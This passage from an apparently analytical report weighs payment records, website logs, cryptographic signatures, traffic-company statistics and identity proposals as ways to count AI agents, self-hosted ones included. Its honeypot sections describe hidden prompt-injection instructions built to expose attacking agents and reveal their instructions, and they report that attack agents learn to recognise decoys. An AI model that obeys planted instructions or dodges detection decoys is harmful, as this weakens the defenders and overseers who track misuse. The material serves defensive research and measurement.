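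Some of the 85% of payments may be genuine. Ling and colleagues accept that an internal group may be a company moving money between its customers' accounts, perhaps for real services. They may also have missed some links, so the unattributed 15% may include payments that aren't genuine. They could trace only $187,861 of that 15% to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, out of $44.1 million in payments overall.

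Faking payments is cheap because the facilitator pays the network's fee, and it can be worthwhile because public sites rank services by number of payments. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totalled about $356,000. Fakes are also hard to recognise because an honest agent paying a fixed price for data shows the same round-the-clock activity and identical small amounts that can indicate fraud on other markets.

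Cumulative totals also don't show that activity has fallen. Base had 64.3 million x402 payments in November 2025 but averaged about 4.4 million a month in the first half of 2026. The sharpest lasting drop began on 1 January, when the largest facilitator started charging a fee, although some of the biggest groups of wallets were winding down at about the same time.

### Why other counts disagree

Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, presents a count of x402 payments on three blockchains by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs. The count excludes self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves about half the money. An ordinary script can also use x402 and leaves exactly the same record as an agent, so Hodge then tries to estimate how much of the remaining money came from agents.

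A payer passes the looser of Hodge's two tests if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. Payers that pass account for 7.5% of the remaining money. The stricter test also requires activity over several months, and either an entry in a public agent registry or payments to more than one seller, which reduces the share to 0.6%. Hodge acknowledges that both tests may miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

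Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses figures from the data company Artemis, which excludes payments it identifies as tests or as "wash" activity, where someone is in effect paying themselves. Four Pillars reports that Artemis judged an average of 63.94% of x402 transactions to be "gamed" between November 2025 and February 2026. Artemis keeps its detailed rules secret so that cheats can't get around them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its results.

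For *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), Bitquery, another analysis company, counted every transfer with the right type of authorisation on five blockchains, without using a list of facilitators. One program for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. Bitquery attributed 71% of the payments to agents based on size and destination, but two repetitive loops accounted for 83% of those payments.

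| Source | Period | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigera Naón | Mid-2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million payments | No filter mentioned |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | 20.5 million payments, $12.8 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 to $1.9 million looks like agents |
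| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not comparable | 109.6 million payments, $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | 18.3 million payments, $2.59 billion | About 2.2 million payments |

The choice of blockchains can't fully explain the gap between Visa's 109.6 million filtered payments and Ling and colleagues' 20.5 million. Visa also includes Solana and Polygon, but adding every payment that Ling and colleagues found on Solana, even unfiltered, would bring their figure to only 70 million. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a much smaller share of x402 payments for Polygon than for Solana. Artemis probably keeps many of the internal payments that Ling and colleagues exclude.

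### Purchases that don't lead to an agent

The owner in the headphone job could give the agent a card number to type into the shop's ordinary checkout. The shop might notice something odd about the visit, but the bank would record a normal purchase by its customer.

This would also distort the trend in declared purchases. Suppose agents make 20,000 card purchases a day, 5,000 of them through Visa's or Mastercard's scheme. If agents move another 5,000 of those purchases to the schemes the following year, the networks will report that agents' purchases have doubled, even though agents are buying no more than before.

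Counting blockchain addresses doesn't give the number of agents, because one operator can control hundreds of addresses and many agents can share one. In Ling and colleagues' data, the busiest 112 wallets made just over half the payments. After the researchers grouped linked wallets, the three busiest operators accounted for more than half. Bitquery found one wallet that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, and the ledger can't show whether it belonged to one agent, a hundred agents or a simple script.

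Registries could help, but joining is voluntary, and Hodge reports that most participants don't declare who owns their agents' addresses. ASPERN's tracker, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, matched only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses (about 1.5%) to a named agent.

### What financial reporting adds

Banks in most countries must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to the authorities. If an agent commits fraud with its owner's card, the bank can tell investigators whose card it was, even if the model runs on a laptop. The bank can attribute the transaction to a person in this way whether or not it knows that an agent was involved.

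x402 has weaker identity checks, because anyone can create a wallet. However, people often get digital currency from an exchange that checks its customers. Ling and colleagues traced the first money in the three self-paying wallets to the exchanges Binance and Gate, which may know who owned them. Coinbase screens payments that go through its facilitator and declines those involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, but that requires only the address, not the owner's name.

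Rules written for people also fit agents badly. Szeftel (2026), in *Agentic payments compliance*, a blog post for a company that sells compliance tools, warns that agents multiply a business's legal duties because no person pauses to review each payment. Hodge adds that x402 payments fall below nearly every value threshold but exceed nearly every count threshold. A bank could therefore overlook suspicious payments because they are tiny, or flag a legitimate agent because it makes thousands of payments.

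Suspicious-activity reports would be a poor basis for counting agents. Banks file them when they suspect a crime, so most agents making lawful purchases would never appear, and a bank can't mention an agent it hasn't recognised. A rise in reports about agents could mean more crime, or just that banks had become better at spotting agents.

The reports are also much more intrusive than a statistic, because they give the authorities a named customer's transactions, usually without the customer's knowledge. A card network could instead publish the monthly number and total value of purchases by declared agents, and the share of those purchases that customers disputed. It would still have to leave out very small groups, as Clio does.

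With x402, individual transactions are already public. Anyone who learns which address belongs to a person's agent can look up every payment it has made, and because x402 charges for each request, the list may resemble a browsing history. An owner can make this harder by using a new address for each purchase, but anyone counting agents by address would then count that agent many times.

### Payments as a choke point

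Payments appeal to a regulator because so few companies process them. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found that three facilitators handled 71% of x402 transactions as of May 2026. Those three and the big card networks could supply figures on a large share of recognisable agent purchases, and could refuse payments to a seller of stolen data. But Cloudflare describes facilitators as optional, so a seller could avoid them by posting payments directly to the ledger.

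A more serious objection is that payment data miss agents that work without buying anything. Programming accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and an agent can edit files on its owner's computer without paying anyone. The Cairn agents could break into websites without buying anything from them. Even an agent that depends on paid services may make no payment for a particular job if its owner has a monthly subscription.

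Payment records are much better suited to studying fraud by shopping agents than to estimating how many agents there are. They could cover both self-hosted and hosted shopping agents, provided the agents identify themselves as agents. But researchers could not infer the number of runs from the number of purchases, because an agent that pays for every web request could make thousands of payments in one job.

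## Websites and online services: counting agents on arrival

Websites can record agents that buy nothing. In the headphone job, the agent visits three shops and buys from one, but all three can log the visit.

The log usually contains the visitor's IP address, the pages it requested, the times of the requests, and the user agent, a label that software supplies to identify itself. None of this shows where the model runs, because the agent framework, not the model, contacts the shop through a browser.

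The IP address shows at most where the browser is running. ChatGPT's cloud browser and a self-hosted agent on a rented server both visit from data centres. An agent framework on a home computer visits from a home connection, even if its model runs on a provider's machines.

Website statistics can therefore include self-hosted agents, but the site usually can't tell them from hosted ones. Whether an agent appears in the count at all depends on how it presents itself:

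- **Declared agents** give a name, and some prove it with a cryptographic signature.
- **Detected agents** give no name, but their behaviour gives them away.
- **Agents taken for people** use an ordinary browser and end up in the figures for human visitors.

### How an agent signs its requests

A name alone is weak evidence, because any program can put any name in its user agent label. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October under the name of a popular consumer agent. Every visit was an attacker's failed attempt to sign in with a stolen password. That same week, the security company Cequence counted about two thirds as many genuine agent visits across five industries.

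Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that makes such impersonation much harder. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works. For the headphone job, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The operator creates two matching keys. The agent keeps the private key, and the operator publishes the public one at a web address.
2. Before it requests a page, the agent uses the private key to sign the shop's domain name, the time, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
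3. The agent sends the signature and that address along with the request.
4. The shop, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key unless it already has a copy.
5. The shop checks the signature against the key. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the shop couldn't get the key, "unverified".

A verified signature shows that somebody with a key listed at that address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

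Someone who copies a signature may also be able to reuse it at the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and an agent can also limit a signature to a single page.

### Whether self-hosted agents can take part

A self-hosted agent can sign its requests like any other, because its operator needs only a key and a web address. Getting sites to trust the signature is harder. The proposed standard leaves that decision to each site, and many sites rely on the company that runs their firewall. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), announced that its firewall would let verified AI agents through automatically. AWS also issues keys to agents that use its hosted browser. AWS explains in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* that a firewall may check whether a signature matches a trusted directory, and that the site's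 owner still decides whether to admit verified bots. A hobbyist's agent could have a valid signature but not be in any such directory.

A website can learn little about an agent's model from a hosted browser's signature. An operator could run a model at home and send the agent's web visits through a browser in the cloud. If only the browser company signs the requests, the website will record that company's name.

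Counting signing addresses does not give the number of agents either, because a large company may use one address for all its customers' agents, while a hobbyist may have an address for a single agent. The hobbyist also has a privacy problem, because every site the agent visits receives the same address. Meunier and Major recommend keys that represent a company or a role instead of a person, but that does little for someone whose only agent does their personal shopping.

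### How far the standard had come by late 2026

Web Bot Auth was still a draft on 1 September 2026, when a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a version by Meunier and Major. That version expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces it.

Large companies had begun using Web Bot Auth. According to the security company CHEQ, OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, Shopify announced support in May 2026 and Google started using it in June. Google says in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* that it doesn't yet sign every request and that some of its agents don't use the system at all. A rise in signed requests could therefore come from Google signing more of its existing traffic. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user agent labels.

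Most requests on the web have no signature. Meunier and Major warn that a site that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". The request could be from a person, a search engine or an agent.

Operators also have a reason not to declare their agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that between a fifth and a quarter of sites refused a declared AI agent that couldn't prove its identity, while Anthropic's verified page-fetcher got in. The operator of a little-known self-hosted agent may get better access by leaving it labeled as an ordinary browser.

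### Palisade's decoy servers

To count agents that don't declare themselves, researchers have to make them behave differently from other visitors. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, tried this with decoy servers at ten IP addresses in several countries (Reworr and Volkov, 2024, *LLM Agent Honeypot*). The servers let attackers log in through SSH, a common tool for controlling a remote computer.

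The researchers used two tests to tell AI agents apart from ordinary attack programs and people. The first placed hidden instructions where an attacker would read them. For example, an attacker who asked for the system's version also received a message about a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary attack program couldn't interpret the message, but an AI agent might enter "Washington". The server would then prompt it to write a poem about its original purpose, which might reveal its instructions.

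A curious person could also enter "Washington", so the other test measured response time. In the researchers' trials, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone wasn't enough to identify an agent, because most ordinary attack programs were just as fast.

In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight possible agents. One of the eight followed the hidden instructions with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

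A copy of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions up to December 2025. Fourteen of them, or about one in 1.2 million, had passed the hidden-instruction test, and three had passed both tests.

Even 14 may overstate the number of agents, because the 14 attempts came from only seven IP addresses. The dashboard places 43% of the possible agents in India, but that is six attempts from two almost identical addresses, which may well belong to the same operator.

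But the decoys could easily have missed agents. They mostly attracted mass attacks on SSH, whereas the Cairn hacker's agents targeted shops' websites. An agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like an ordinary program, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions.

The timing test may also work less well for self-hosted agents. A large model running on a home computer, or one that reasons at length before answering, can take much longer than 1.7 seconds to respond. An agent using such a model could follow the hidden instructions and still not count as confirmed.

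### Identifying the model behind an attack

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that require a visitor to provide useful evidence before it gets what it wants. This newer method doesn't depend on an agent obeying hidden instructions. One decoy appears to hold passwords and keys for a group of substations. To get them, the agent must state which model it uses, write some text and wait through a deliberate delay.

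The researchers compare the text with samples from known models, which differ in wording and in the details they include. The delay helps identify the agent framework, because frameworks have different time limits. Some frameworks also hide passwords from the model, so an agent that later tries to log in with a masked password shows that its framework does this.

In laboratory tests, the method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time and the right framework out of four in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false model name, the stated names became useless, but the agents' writing still helped identify the model.

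These results don't show how many agents are attacking real systems. An attacker might use a model that isn't among the 15, which the text classifier would label as the closest match. Agents can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that recognised 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions listed the warning signs, compared with 19% without the list.

The method could still provide some evidence about self-hosting. If it correctly identifies a closed model such as Claude, the agent is not self-hosted, but an agent running an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's could be hosted or self-hosted, as with the Cairn hacker.

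Decoy operators could collect more of this evidence than they do now. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report mainly from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend that existing operators start recording agent activity. Real shops can't easily use the same tricks, because few customers would complete a writing task before buying something.

### Why rare agents are hard to count

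A detector can be very accurate and still produce a useless count if agents are rare. Suppose a shop gets a million visits, 1,000 from agents and the rest from people, and its detector recognises 99% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. It would count 10,980 agent visits, about 11 times the true number, because 9,990 of the flagged visits came from people.

| | Agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
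| Visits | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Visits the detector flags | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |

The shop would report nearly 11 times as many agent visits as it really had, and only 9% of the flagged visits would be from agents.

If the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the total with the formula used earlier for rented machines:

true share = (flagged share − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = (0.01098 − 0.01) / 0.98 = 0.1%.

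This correction is fragile when agents are rare. If the detector actually flags 1.1% of people, not the 1% the shop assumes, it will flag 11,979 visits, and the shop will calculate that agents make up 0.2% of visits, twice the true figure.

Palisade's figures are even more sensitive to false positives. If one in a million interactions from people or ordinary programs had passed the hidden-instruction test, there would have been about 17 false detections, more than the 14 detections on the dashboard.

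### What the traffic companies count

Companies that protect websites see far more traffic than any single online shop. But in their reports, they often count agents together with crawlers, which are programs that collect pages for search engines or for training AI models.

Wording matters when interpreting Cloudflare's figures. HotHardware reports that by June 2026 bots were making 57.5% of requests in Cloudflare's data, and VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* specifies that these were requests for web pages. The Cloudflare blog post *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) describes this kind of majority as a historic threshold for "agent traffic", but its figure covers all non-human traffic, including search crawlers and simple scripts, which existed long before AI agents.

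Cloudflare's narrower figures are more useful. Its *2025 Year in Review* attributed 4.2% of page requests to AI bots, excluding Google's main crawler, which made another 4.5%. Many of those AI bots were also crawlers. The closest category to agents is "user action" bots, which Cloudflare defines as those that visit a site as part of a task a user has given them. Their traffic grew more than 15-fold during the year, but Cloudflare charts it on a normalised scale, which shows growth but not the number of requests.

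Akamai, which also delivers and protects websites, has published figures that are hard to reconcile. *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026) states that AI bots made up 47.9% of traffic to commerce sites in December 2025. A month earlier, Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) had put AI bots at nearly 1% of all bot traffic on the company's network. Commerce sites may attract more AI bots than other sites, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

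A more likely explanation is that the 47.9% includes every kind of bot. In *Akamai warns commerce is top target for AI bot attacks*, Mitchell (2026) at one point describes the figure as the share of automated traffic. He also reports that training crawlers made up more than 70% of the AI bot activity Akamai detected in commerce.

*Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026. Two Meta crawlers made 49.7% of them. Agentic browsers, which can click and fill in forms for a user, made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of the quarter's average monthly total.

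The September figure was nearly five times August's, partly because Meta's personal agent Muse became fully available on 22 September and generated a third of the month's agentic browser traffic. A single product launch can therefore change the trend considerably.

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) gives an even larger increase, of 7,851% in a year, for traffic from agents and agentic browsers. This roughly 80-fold growth could be from 1,000 requests to 80,000 or from a million to 80 million. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that HUMAN Security's data cover only its own platform and that malicious traffic often disguises its origin.

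The companies also have something to sell:

| Company | What its main figure covers | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | All bots that request web pages | Sells bot protection and helps publishers charge AI companies for content |
| Akamai | Probably all bots on commerce sites | Sells bot protection |
| DataDome | AI crawlers and agentic browsers | Sells bot protection |
| HUMAN Security | Agents and agentic browsers | Sells protection against fraud and bots |

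All four companies benefit if website owners believe that automated traffic is growing quickly. That incentive is a reason to check the definition behind a headline figure before repeating it, but it doesn't make the figures wrong, and the companies have data that independent researchers lack.

None of these figures is a number of agents, because one agent can make many requests.

### Agent-written code on GitHub

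Agents leave work on GitHub, the site where many developers store and review code. That work stays public, so researchers can examine it later without depending on a security company's figures.

Researchers can find coding agents' contributions by the marks they leave. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, may come from the agent's own account. The agent's name may also appear in the name of the branch, the separate copy of the code that contains the change, or in a line of the description that lists the agent as a co-author.

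These marks usually identify a product, not where its model runs. If a developer runs Claude Code with a local model, the contribution could still list Claude as co-author. A GitHub count can therefore include some self-hosted agents under the wrong name.

Unmarked contributions are a bigger problem. A developer can turn off the co-author line, delete it or submit the agent's code from their own account, and a home-made agent framework may never add a mark. If the marks are genuine, the count of marked contributions is only a minimum for the number made by agents.

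The missing marks also distort comparisons between agents and people. Suppose developers submit 100,000 pull requests, and project maintainers accept them at the following rates:

| Who wrote the code | Pull requests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, marked | 10,000 | 60% |
| Agent, unmarked | 10,000 | 80% |
| Person | 80,000 | 75% |

The unmarked code might be accepted more often because developers checked it carefully before submitting it under their own names. In this example, maintainers accept 70% of all the agents' work and 75% of people's. But a researcher who relies on marks will report 60% for agents and, by counting the unmarked code as human, 75.6% for people. The gap then looks about three times as large as it is.

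GitHub contributions are also a poor measure of how much agents do, because a long coding session may produce one pull request or none. Outside researchers can't see private projects, though GitHub could include them in its own totals.

### Agents that look like people

Some agents are hard to detect even for companies that specialise in detecting them. Pogorelec describes traffic that appeared on a telecom company's sites in September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting themselves as ordinary desktop browsers.

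A browser update exposed them, because the company's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in 48 hours. That suggested a single operator had updated a large group of cloud browsers at once.

This method wouldn't identify a self-hosted agent that uses its owner's browser, because that browser updates along with everyone else's. The agent's IP address wouldn't help much either. DataDome found that 99.3% of requests in a sample of Muse traffic came from cloud and similar networks, but an agent on a home computer shares its owner's home connection. It may also be signed in to the owner's accounts.

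Behaviour can still reveal some of these agents. Cequence reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that conventional bot scores would have missed about 82% of that traffic. However, repeated failed logins are suspicious whether a person or an agent makes them. An agent comparing headphones behaves much like a human shopper, so a shop has less evidence to identify it.

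Many sites may make little effort to detect agents. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten of DataDome's automated test visitors. Some owners may have been willing to admit them, but a site that doesn't check its visitors can't reliably count agents.

### Separate visits and offline work

Each site also sees only part of what an agent does, as the Cairn hacker's victims did. If each of the three shops in the headphone job reported one agent visit, the total would be three agents instead of one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacks to become harder to reconstruct as attackers split their work across several models and platforms.

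A company that protects many sites can connect some of the visits to each other. More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network. If the 1,200 Cairn targets were typical, about 240 of them would have been Cloudflare customers, and the company might have noticed the same IP addresses attacking many sites. This would have been harder if the hacker kept changing addresses.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about sophisticated attacks by open models running on private machines, where neither a model provider nor a cloud company could observe them. The attacks would still have to reach their targets, so the targets' logs might be the only outside record of what the agents did.

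Self-hosted agents can do many useful jobs, such as sorting photos, summarising documents or editing code, entirely on their owners' computers. Websites and online services will have no record of this work.

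## Would mandatory agent identity have the same blind spot?

A government could require every agent to carry an identifier. Some people hope aggregate statistics could partly replace this more intrusive measure. Whether the requirement would cover self-hosted agents depends on who has to supply the identifier and who checks for it.

### What an identifier would contain

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI led two proposals in 2024. One, *Visibility into AI Agents*, describes an identifier as a label on some of an agent's outputs. On a web request, it could be an extra line in the header, the part that describes the request. The label could show only that an agent was involved, or it could identify a particular one. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the underlying system's test results, the agent's goal and tools, and the people and companies responsible for it.

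*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is more precise about what gets an identifier: each instance, roughly one user's chat session with an AI system. If the owner in the headphone job starts a new session next week, the agent gets a new identifier. An instance is therefore close to a run, the unit in the bias formula, and counting identifiers would give long jobs less weight than counting tokens does. The count would still have some oddities, such as a second instance when a user asks for a different answer to the same prompt.

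Each ID combines a unique string with other information. For the headphone agent, the string might be "shopper-4:7f3a", where the first half identifies the system and the second the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest adding links to the system's documentation, to a database of past incidents, and to the IDs of any agents that created this one or were created by it. They would include the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure, and perhaps let only government authorities see it.

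In both proposals, the deployer normally attaches the identifier. A deployer is a company that runs an AI system and serves it to users, which includes model providers. OpenAI can attach it reliably for ChatGPT's agent because it also runs the agent's browser. A provider that only supplies a model through an API has less control, because the customer's framework contacts the shop. The provider can send an identifier with the model's output, but the customer can write the framework to discard it.

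### What the proposals suggest for self-hosted agents

*IDs for AI Systems* largely leaves self-hosted agents to future work. Chan and colleagues warn that if services start requiring IDs, people who run their own agents will need an easy way to get one. Otherwise, services will lock them out or they will have to use a deployer.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) discusses the problem in more detail, covering both self-hosted agents and agents that a user assembles from several companies' systems. In the second case, no single company's part may seem important enough to need an identifier.

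One proposed remedy relies on cloud companies. A customer running a vast number of agents could do a lot of damage, but would also use enough computing power to stand out. The cloud company could then ask for proof that the agents have identifiers. Like other cloud records, this check would miss agents running on laptops.

Another remedy is for the services that agents visit to check their identifiers. A bank could restrict access for agents without identifiers from deployers it trusts. This could affect agents on any hardware, without anyone having to find them first. However, an agent could avoid the bank's API and use the website as a person would. Chan and colleagues suggest better tests to detect disguised agents, or requiring proof of human identity before high-risk actions, though they note that agents might forge or steal identity documents.

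They also expected many people to prefer APIs because software can use them more easily than web pages. This argument was stronger in 2024, when AI systems still had trouble operating websites.

The remaining suggestions depend more on incentives. Free tools could make it easy to add an identifier voluntarily. The law could let courts consider a missing identifier when deciding whether an operator is liable for harm. That would give honest operators a reason to comply but have less effect on those who don't expect to be caught.

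Neither proposal calls for identifiers on every agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* recommends more research before anyone adopts its measures, and *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments in which services still admit agents without IDs.

### NIST's project and disclosure laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on agent identity in 2026, mainly for organisations that manage their own agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents that manage calendars, analyse security data or write software. The project would produce a practical guide rather than a rule. It would initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a shop deal with an agent running on a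 stranger's laptop. Later stages might cover individuals' agents.

Over 600 formal responses followed, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk that described the demonstration project as still "planned". The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the original paper had "AI".)

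NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future* argues that each agent should have its own identifier, tied to the user or system operating it. Many people instead share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell who did what. NIST expects consumers' agents to be harder to manage than companies' own, because a business has little control over a visiting agent's identity and may mistake the agent for a person. The post also warns that locally run agents make it hard to keep a central register. NIST continued the series in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

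The US government has a similar problem with its own agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities.

Some laws already require AI systems to disclose that they are not human. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

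These rules don't require a bot to reveal which agent it is or who runs it. They also protect people, and the headphone agent deals with the shops' web servers, so it could probably compare prices and place the order without disclosing anything to the shops.

### Three designs and three agents

A stricter law could place the main duty on any of three groups:

- **Model providers** would have to issue an identifier to each agent that uses their models.
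- **Operators** would have to register their agents, wherever the models run. A draft submitted to the IETF outlines a possible system, with a hierarchy of registries and an identity document for each agent.
- **Receiving services** would have to refuse agents without a valid identifier.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each send an agent to buy headphones. Ana's agent uses a closed model through its maker's API. Ben runs a model on his own computer and has registered his agent. Carl also runs a model on his own computer, but his agent is unregistered and uses an ordinary browser.

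| | Providers issue identifiers | Operators must register | Services must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent** | Identified, if her framework passes the identifier on | Identified, if she registers it | Admitted with an identifier |
| **Ben's agent** | Not identified, because no provider is involved | Identified | Admitted, if the shop accepts his registry |
| **Carl's agent** | Not identified | Not identified, though Carl is breaking the rule | Admitted as a person, unless the shop detects it |

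If only providers issue identifiers, Ben's agent is as anonymous as Carl's, even though Ben is happy to identify it. Registration fixes this for Ben but depends on his cooperation. A duty to refuse unidentified agents gives Ben a practical reason to register, because his agent can't shop openly without an identifier, but it also encourages Carl to make his agent look more like a person.

### The argument step by step

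The argument that mandatory identity has much the same blind spot as telemetry goes like this:

1. A model provider can issue identifiers only to agents that use its servers, so provider-issued identifiers miss every self-hosted agent.
2. An operator can register a self-hosted agent but can also choose not to, and people with something to hide are the least likely to register.
3. A receiving service can demand an identifier from a self-hosted agent, but only if it knows that the visitor is an agent.
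4. An agent in an ordinary browser can pass for a person.
5. The service must therefore let some unidentified agents in or ask all visitors to prove that they are people.

The first step is hard to dispute. Provider-issued identifiers may even cover fewer agents than telemetry does, because Ana's provider can log her requests whether or not her framework passes the identifier on.

The second step is right about criminals but may be too pessimistic about everyone else. *IDs for AI Systems* gives the example of HTTPS, the secure form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations encouraged it. Agent identifiers might spread similarly if they gave agents access to services that would otherwise refuse them. But while a browser can always detect that a website doesn't use HTTPS and warn the user, a shop that mistakes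 Carl's agent for a person won't know that an identifier is missing.

How often agents pass for people depends on the detector. The shop in the previous section has a detector that recognises 99% of its 1,000 agent visitors but also flags 9,990 people. If 600 of the agents present valid identifiers, the shop will refuse 396 of the other 400, along with all the people it flagged. About 96% of the visitors it turns away will be human, and correcting the total afterwards would not help them.

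The last step leaves out a compromise that Chan and colleagues suggest, which is that services could slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them. If a shop applied the same limit to every visitor without an identifier, it wouldn't need to know which ones were people. Most people would never notice a limit of 60 pages an hour, and neither would Carl, whose agent needs only a few pages. An agent that probed the site all day, as the Cairn agents did, would make much slower progress unless it spread its requests over many addresses. The limit would restrict what unidentified agents could do, but it wouldn't show how many there were.

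### Proving that a visitor is a person

A service that wants to refuse every unidentified agent needs some other way to admit people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. It would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted organisation, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person and doesn't already have one of its credentials.
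2. It issues a digital credential, which the person might keep on their phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential, without showing which one.
4. The website receives a pseudonym for that person. The pseudonym stays the same on later visits, but other websites receive different ones.

A shop can therefore ban a pseudonym or limit it to one account. It can't find out the person's name or match its records with another shop's, and the issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

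A personhood credential doesn't identify an agent, so Ana's and Ben's agents would still need agent identifiers. It also can't prove that a person is making each click. Carl could let his agent use his credential, and the shop would record the visit as human.

The main benefit is that it limits how many identities one person can use on a site. If Carl runs 1,000 agents on one credential, they all share one pseudonym at each shop, and the shop can ban them together. This would help against someone who opens thousands of fake accounts on one site.

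Mandatory agent identity would be less useful against a campaign like the one that used Cairn. To protect privacy, each of the 1,200 targets would see a different pseudonym, which would make it harder to discover that one person was behind all the attacks. Attackers can also avoid the check if they find a way in that doesn't require a login, such as the forgotten system in one of the Cairn projects.

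Mandatory agent identity would only partly solve the problem of counting agents. A shop could sort its visitors into those with an agent identifier, those with proof of personhood and those with neither, and publish the three totals. But agents using their owners' credentials would be counted as people. To get these totals, the shop would have to ask every visitor for proof, including people who have never used an agent.

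### How a missing identifier differs from missing telemetry

A model provider can't count agents that never contact it, but a service that requires identifiers can at least detect when one is missing.

Suppose a company offers an API meant only for agents and receives 10,000 requests in a day, 7,000 of them with valid identifiers. The company can count the 3,000 unidentified requests, even if it knows nothing else about them. A model provider that answers 7,000 requests can't count the requests that self-hosted models answered, because its logs would be the same whether there were 3,000 of them or 3 million.

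The 3,000 requests aren't a count of self-hosted agents. Some may come from agents like Ana's whose frameworks dropped the identifier, while Ben's self-hosted agent would be among the 7,000. On an ordinary website, a missing identifier reveals much less, because most visitors are people.

Identifiers have a gap of their own, because a service can check only the agents that visit it:

| Agent | Provider telemetry | Identifiers checked on arrival |
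|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, edits files on its owner's computer | Recorded | No record |
| Self-hosted, visits with an identifier | No record | Recorded and identifiable |
| Self-hosted, uses an agents' API without an identifier | No record | Recorded as unidentified |
| Self-hosted, passes for a person | No record | Recorded as a person |
| Self-hosted, never contacts an outside service | No record | No record |

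A government that replaced provider telemetry with identity checks would learn about some self-hosted agents but miss a lot of the work done by agents on hosted models. Coding agents, for example, may do much of their work without visiting a service that checks identifiers.

### Attributing a single event

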